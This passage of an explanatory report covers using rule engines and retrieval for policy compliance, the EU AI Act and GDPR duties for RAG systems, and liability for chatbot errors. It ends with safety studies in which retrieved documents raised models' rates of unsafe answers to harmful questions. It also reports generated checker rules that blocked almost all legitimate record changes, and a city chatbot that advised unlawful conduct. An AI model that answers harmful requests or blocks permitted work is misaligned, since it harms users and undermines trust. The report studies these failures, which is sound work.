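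Prolog follows its program exactly, so a wrong answer means that the model mistranslated something. With full translation, 20% of GPT-5's programs that produced an answer gave a wrong one, compared with 44% of GPT-4.1's. Case translation reduced both rates to between 8% and 10%. The hand-coded statutes and the worked examples both contributed to that improvement, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

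Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what the errors would cost. They charged $270 for each case the system passed to a professional, 20% of any substantial underpayment, and the full amount of any overpayment. Direct calculation with GPT-5 got 76% of the cases right but cost $299 per case on average, no better than sending every case to a professional. The $299 estimate is very uncertain. Case translation with GPT-5 cost about $16 per case. A few large errors can outweigh many correct answers, which is a good reason to let a system decline some cases.

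Requiring two methods to agree is safer still. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same figure directly and by case translation before answering, it answered 47 cases, all correctly. With so few cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with case translation for 12 models, five of which are shown in the table. The comparison included SARA's yes-or-no questions.

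| Model | Tax amounts, direct | Tax amounts, solver | Yes/no, direct | Yes/no, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 87.5% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% | 83.3% | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 82.0% |

With the solver, all 12 models did better on tax amounts but worse on yes-or-no questions. The losses were largest on questions that need no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. GPT-5 answered 90% of these correctly by itself and 81% with the solver. Jurayj and colleagues point out that the hand-coded statutes accept each kind of fact in only one form, although other forms would be equally reasonable. A model can therefore interpret a case correctly but describe it in a way the program does not recognise.

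Kordjamshidi and colleagues also changed numbers in the statutes and cases to test whether the models had memorised the published answers. On yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly, but stayed at 95% when it used the solver. Memorisation probably explains only part of the drop, because many of the new questions propose an amount within 5% of the correct one, which makes a false statement harder to reject. When GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself, its accuracy fell only from 80% to 74%.

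These models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Sol's 95.0% on PolicyBench suggests that current models calculate much better, so the solver's advantage on tax amounts has probably shrunk.

Simpson and colleagues claim that rule engines still have an advantage on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". They work for Aethis, which develops a rule engine, and the results are the company's own. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on spacecraft certification. It then failed all ten repeat attempts at each of the other seven. A prompt that addressed the problem reduced wrong refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrong approvals.

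By April, the same model was wrong on only 1.5% of these cases, although no version change had been announced. The engine matched the expected answers on all 225 of the company's cases because those answers came from the same formal rules. On a harder set of 20 insurance cases, GPT-5.4 and the engine both got every answer right. The company's better argument is that a model's accuracy can change without notice, while an encoded rule gives the same result until somebody edits it.

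### How often models mistranslate policies

Tax results reveal mistranslations only through wrong answers, so Yu and colleagues looked for defects in the rules themselves. They had a small open model extract rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the benchmark in which Cao found ambiguities. Structural defects stopped 37% of the 79 candidate airline rules and 13% of the 53 candidate retail rules from working properly.

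For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step. Another rule required the customer's approval for eight tools that only read data, such as the one that checks a flight's status. A much larger model made fewer such errors, but six of its 91 candidate rules still relied on information that the relevant tool does not receive.

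A program can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, but this comparison misses rules that work but have the wrong meaning. Yu and colleagues looked for those by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. During development, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in conversations where the agent had completed its task correctly.

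After these repairs, the checker reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that change airline records, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent made 116 such calls with the checker, compared with 353 without it. The airline rate without the checker drops from 66.3% to 36.8% if the policy is read as letting a customer confirm several changes at once. Yu and colleagues measured violations against a reference encoding of the policy, so they did not count violations of any clause missing from it.

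Other translations have done better on tests. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model produced 16 rules from the airline policy in a single call, and they passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the airline, retail and telecom policies with 45 rules. A model drafted them and people corrected them, but two were still stricter than the policy. One of them concerns how often an agent may modify an order, which Cao had found ambiguous.

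A study that measures only how much a checker blocks can easily miss that the checker is too strict. Mondl and colleagues, of the security company Sondera, generated rules from an 88-rule policy for assistants that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23 of those rules, so automatic translation covered more of the policy. But on non-malicious tasks, the generated rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the assistant tried to change a record. Two of the most frequently triggered rules required the assistant to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation first. Such rules may be sensible, but an assistant that never follows those steps would be useless with this checker. The study did not measure how many tasks the assistant could still complete.

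Several methods look for mistranslations without a correct version to compare against. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statute into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates the same requirement several times and treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. Both methods can catch unstable translations, but they wouldn't reliably catch the missing premium exception, because a model that wasn't given the premium terms would probably omit the exception every time.

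Human review is also limited because formal rules are hard to read. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to policies that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time unaided and 93% with a tool that summarised which requests a policy allows. The bank could give its policy staff a table of sample customers and decisions, like the one above, instead of the code.

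### Retrieving the text behind the rules

Retrieval can help with translation by finding the text that the rules should represent. This search happens before deployment, so it can be slow and thorough. The bank could search its collection for every document that mentions late fees, waivers or account benefits, and have an employee check the results. STARA's 3.3 hours per legal question would be far too slow for a waiting customer, but acceptable for a rule that the bank will apply thousands of times.

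Retrieval can also find worked examples. For each tax case, Jurayj and colleagues had a small model rank the other 99 by similarity of logical structure. The top five gave the translator examples of how to represent particular facts, which a search for similar wording might not have found.

Some systems also use retrieval at run time to select which conditions to test, which brings back the risk that the search will miss a relevant one. *QuadSentinel* (2025) retrieves the top k conditions by similarity, but it also keeps a graph that links each type of action to the conditions it requires. With such a graph, a refund would always trigger the waiver check, however the customer worded the request.

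Each rule should cite its source passage. Mondl and colleagues label every generated rule this way, so a reviewer can trace a blocked action back to the policy. *PolicyLLM* criticises retrieval and prompting because they leave no record of which rules applied to an output. A checker can log which condition failed and for what values.

### Vague terms, missing facts and changing law

Some rules contain terms that nobody can define completely in advance, which legal theorists call open-textured. Suppose the bank also waives fees when a customer had a "reasonable" excuse. A hospital stay probably qualifies and a holiday probably does not, but no list of excuses will cover every case. The SARA results do not address this difficulty, because the statutes in the dataset were edited to make them unambiguous.

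A developer can replace a vague term in a bank's policy with a precise one, such as a hospital stay of at least three days. The program can then test it, but this changes the policy, and the bank will refuse some customers with good excuses. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as another example of a rule that is hard to check. A limit of 24 hours would be easy to check but would also permit a needless delay of 23 hours.

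Alternatively, a model or an employee can judge the vague term, and the program can do the rest. The checker might require a recorded decision on the excuse before it allows the refund. This guarantees that somebody or something made the decision, but not that it was right. If a model makes it, the program no longer strictly enforces that part of the rule. A small refund may not justify an employee's time, but closing someone's account probably does.

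Even precise wording can have two meanings. Cao found 15 ambiguities in the airline policy, including a clause that allows compensation for a delayed flight "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation. The models usually read this as requiring the customer to change or cancel first. The benchmark's answers don't require this, and the models succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts at the two affected tasks. A model that translates such a clause into a formal rule may choose one interpretation without flagging the ambiguity.

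A formal language also needs a term for everything the rule refers to. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English requirements into a logic that can express the order of events. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strict test sets, after its developers removed 48% of the benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. On real driving law, the main obstacle was a lack of suitable basic terms. The bank would have the same problem if its policy excluded fees "caused by a bank error" but its records did not include the cause of each fee, because translating the rule cannot supply that information.

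When the law or the policy changes, an organisation that uses retrieval and a checker together has to update both the text and the program. Kordjamshidi and colleagues did this in the tax experiment, which is why the solver handled new numbers well. If the bank raises the standard limit to two waivers and updates only the policy page, the assistant will tell a customer that she qualifies and the checker will then block her refund. Each rule's reference to its source passage can prevent this if a change to the passage automatically suspends the rule until somebody reviews it.

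Dates need similar care. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when a model translated legal statements into code, it left out time limits unless the prompt required them. That model dates from January 2024, and newer ones should do better, but the error is hard to notice because the code still runs. A checker for the bank needs to store the date each version of the waiver limit took effect, so that it can apply the old limit to a fee charged before the change if the bank's policy requires it.

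## Legal duties that retrieved documents do not discharge

A bank that keeps its policy pages and its checker consistent with each other can still break the law, because it also has duties about how it tests the assistant, what it records, whose data it puts in the index, and what happens when a customer relies on a wrong answer. Retrieving a summary of these duties may improve the model's reply, but the bank has to meet most of them before or after the model writes it.

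### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act reserves its main requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

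Some lighter duties already apply. The EU AI Act's transparency rules generally took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of text generators already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Retrieval does not help with either duty. A developer meets the first with a notice in the interface and the second with a program that adds the marking.

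Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so adding or removing a retriever does not by itself change its classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because it serves one of the purposes in Annex III. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *High-risk AI systems*, lists the eight areas these purposes belong to, which include education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples from the last of these areas that are close to common uses of RAG.

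| Intended use | Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Answering a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits | High-risk |
| Giving a case handler existing facts, such as the applicant's age | In a listed area, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Judging the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | High-risk |
| Explaining a credit application form to customers | Not high-risk |
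| Handling complaints about loan decisions, without assessing creditworthiness | Not high-risk |

On this reasoning, the late-fee assistant is probably not high-risk, because it does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. A benefits office's chatbot could become high-risk more easily. It returns facts if it searches only the applicant's file, but if someone adds the benefit regulations to the index and case handlers start asking how the rules apply to the applicant, the same software performs the task in the first row of the table.

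According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the Commission's view is that human involvement, such as leaving the final decision to a person, does not affect the classification, because it can't alter what the system is for. The factual chatbot's exemption does depend partly on the case handler reviewing the information, but the chatbot must also leave the whole evaluation to that person.

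The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### Accuracy, records and human oversight

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The provider must declare that level, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The article sets no figure, so the appropriate level depends on the task.

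Retrieval often raises accuracy, but the provider can declare an accuracy level only after testing the complete system on cases with known answers. Citations cannot replace this test, because a link proves only that a document exists. The legal research tools in the Stanford study often hallucinated while citing real documents.

The test result can also go out of date when the documents change. Suppose the benefits office measures 95% accuracy on 400 questions and then adds 2,000 new circulars to the index. The model is the same, but the new passages can displace old ones from the top k results. The office should repeat the test after any large update. With 400 questions, chance alone can move the result by about two percentage points in either direction, so the test would show a fall to 90% but could easily miss a fall to 94%.

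Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's output, for example with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Retrieval gives them another route, because anyone who can add a document to the collection can put text in the prompt. The office needs to control who may add documents, and a better retriever won't replace that security work.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify when the system presents a risk and monitor it while it is in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a benefits chatbot has to work out what its own logs need to contain.

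To reconstruct how a system produced a wrong answer, an investigator needs the query, the case data, the model version, the output, and the identity and version of every passage in the prompt. The answer's citations are not enough, because they omit passages that the model received but did not cite, and a linked page may have changed since.

The logs must also help identify a "substantial modification". The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment of the system, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The provider can plan for routine updates to a collection. But connecting the benefit regulations to a chatbot assessed only for looking up facts would probably be a substantial modification, because it changes what the chatbot is for. A developer might see this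 as adding a folder, so the office should review new collections as it would review new software.

*Article 14* requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output.

Retrieved passages help a reviewer compare an answer with its source, but they are less useful for noticing what is missing from them. A reviewer who sees the bank's late-fee page and a refusal based on it cannot tell from these that the premium terms contain an exception. Citations may also worsen automation bias, since participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely checked them.

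The office can measure whether oversight works by mixing answers with known errors into the reviewers' queue. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors, about 2% of decisions will still be wrong after review (0.05 × 0.4). This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is optimistic if the real ones come from missing passages. Reviewers need the applicant's records, all the relevant rules, and enough time to disagree with the system.

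### Personal data in the index

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, even to low-risk assistants. The most detailed guidance specific to RAG comes from the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities. Its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) examines systems that store embeddings in a vector database and run on the organisation's own computers. Using a cloud service raises further questions about who is responsible for which part.

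Building an index from personal data is itself processing of that data, so a bank that turns customers' letters into passages and vectors needs a legal basis even before anyone asks the assistant a question. The bank also has to check whether the new use fits the purpose for which it collected the letters. Once indexed, a complaint letter filed to settle one dispute becomes searchable by meaning, and the assistant might retrieve it in an unrelated conversation. The simplest protection is to leave such letters out. If the assistant needs only the bank's policies, the index doesn't have to contain customer data, and a separate lookup can fetch the one account in question.

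For data that does belong in the index, the German authorities see real advantages over data in a model's weights.

| | Documents and index | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roles can restrict each user to certain documents | Nobody can control which user draws on which learned information |
| Correction | Someone edits the document and updates its passages | Largely unsolved |
| Erasure | A program can find and delete individual entries, including when a retention period ends | Largely unsolved |
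| Traceability | A log can show which passages entered the prompt | How the model turned them into an answer remains opaque |

Because of these controls, the authorities accept that a RAG system may process sensitive data, such as health records, if the system meets the legal requirements and nobody trains the model on that data. The developer has to build the controls, for instance by enforcing access rights before the passages reach the prompt.

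The order in which the program ranks passages and removes forbidden ones also matters. Suppose an employee may read only one of the five passages that best match a query. If the program selects the top five and then removes the forbidden ones, the model receives one passage. If it removes forbidden documents before ranking, the model receives the five best passages the employee may read. Both methods protect the data, but the first can leave the model with very little evidence for its answer.

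A record that has to be corrected or erased may also have copies in the retrieval index and the logs. Suppose a bank's file on a customer wrongly records a missed payment. After the bank corrects the file, the old passage and its vector remain in the index until the bank updates it. The old text may also remain in the logs, if they store the full prompt. Logging only the identity and version of each passage avoids this copy, but once the bank has erased the passage, nobody can reconstruct the answers that used it. The bank therefore has to set a retention period that suits both its duty to correct or erase data and its duty to account for past answers.

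Retrieval has even less effect on what the model learned in training. The authorities emphasise that an unlawfully trained model remains unlawfully trained when used in a RAG system. They also warn that the model may link a retrieved record with something it learned about the same person, and that the link may not be visible in the answer. They offer no standard remedy and require organisations to look for effective measures at the design stage. A smaller model may help because it may have memorised less personal data, and a system that gets its facts from documents has less need for a large model.

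When the legal basis requires weighing an organisation's interests against those of the people affected, the authorities accept that RAG may still count in the organisation's favour as part of measures that reduce the risk to those people. These measures have to go beyond what the law already requires, so securing the organisation's database, for example, doesn't count.

The guidance is strictest on web search. An organisation that connects outside sources must check that it may lawfully use them and that the data is suitable and correct, and the authorities consider that web search usually fails this test. This is hard to reconcile with the many products that let a model search the web freely. The guidance comes from regulators in one country, and a court might be more lenient, but a German company that uses web search to answer questions about named people would be taking a considerable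 risk.

The rules may also change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process.

### Responsibility for wrong answers

A company can owe compensation for a chatbot's wrong answer even when that answer links to the correct information. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

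Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that the correct policy was on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the airline responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

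The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes in the decision actually imply damages of $670.88, because two of its sums are each off by $10.)

The link in the chatbot's reply served the same purpose as a citation in a RAG system, so the decision is a warning to companies that rely on citations for protection. It is not evidence that RAG failed, because the wrong answer may well have come from a fixed script. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released.

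The decision also leaves room for a better defence. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. A company with records of careful testing could submit them as evidence of that care, whereas Air Canada didn't submit the contract terms it relied on. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court.

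The safest control for answers that commit a company to paying money is to have people approve the wording in advance and a program display it unchanged. The model then only identifies which policy the customer is asking about, so it can still pick the wrong policy but can't invent a 90-day window.

People who followed advice from New York City's chatbot for business owners could break the law themselves. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, the news organisations The Markup and The City found that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

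According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), the city's commissioner for small businesses, an official responsible for the chatbot, had mentioned the Air Canada case during a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." The city still left the chatbot online after the findings became public.

In January 2026, The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to end the city's chatbot, but that the city had no date for taking it down. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. VICE reports that Mamdani then discontinued it.

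The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, but that does not establish whether it retrieved official documents before answering. Even with a perfect retriever, the city would have needed to test the chatbot for unlawful advice. Lawyers could have written a few hundred questions about tips, wages, tenants and similar subjects, noting which answers would be unlawful, and the city could have delayed the launch until the chatbot passed. The city could also have provided fixed answers on the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm.

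### Required statements and validated systems

Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, requires a lender that advertises the amount of a loan payment to also state the repayment terms and the annual percentage rate. This duty could apply to a bank chatbot's reply that promotes a loan by mentioning "$200 a month", but the retriever may have found a passage with the payment and not the rate. A program outside the model can check the draft for a payment amount and add the missing terms from the product database, or block the reply if it can't find them.

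Prescription drug advertising in the United States must present a fair balance of a drug's benefits and side effects. Similarity search works against this duty, because a question about whether a drug works will tend to retrieve passages about its benefits. Automatically adding the approved safety information partly solves this problem, but the balance of the whole reply is still a matter of judgment, and a company would normally want an expert to approve such text before patients see it.

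US regulations require drug manufacturers to check computers and other automated equipment regularly under a written programme, and to keep records of the checks. If a RAG system gives operators cleaning instructions, having the approved procedure in the collection isn't enough, because the answer also depends on how the software splits documents, the embedding model, the value of k, the prompt and the language model. The manufacturer has to control all of these and test again when one changes, which is very difficult if a supplier updates a hosted model without telling them.

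The draft EU annex on AI in drug manufacturing, which the European Commission published for consultation in July 2025, went further and excluded language models from critical uses. A manufacturer could still use a model to find the right procedure and then display the approved document itself, with its version number. The operator would lose the convenience of a summary but would read the exact text that the quality department signed.

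### Retrieval and refusals

Organisations also rely on models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, but retrieval can weaken this behaviour. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. An automated judge labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Retrieval markedly changed the behaviour of eight models, with large increases in unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

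Harmful documents explain only a small part of this increase, because 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
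| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

An and colleagues found that models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, and sometimes added harmful details from their own training despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to summarising sources. Gemma's low rate of harmful answers with harmless documents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the model used documents poorly and declined 22% of ordinary questions.

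A later test had more mixed results. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions and selected the documents themselves to remove the retriever's influence. All five models produced the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen-2.5 clearly less safe. Unrelated documents led to the safest behaviour, so a longer prompt does not by itself cause the problem.

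Harmless documents therefore make some models less safe, but not all. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently. The later study also left out specialised questions, such as legal and medical ones. Yet in the earlier study, tailored financial advice and unauthorised legal practice were among Llama-3-8B's weakest areas even without retrieval. Good safety results from a model's developer don't guarantee that a bank's assistant will decline to give personal investment advice. The bank has to repeat those tests with its own documents in the prompt, and use a separate filter on the replies if the model fails.
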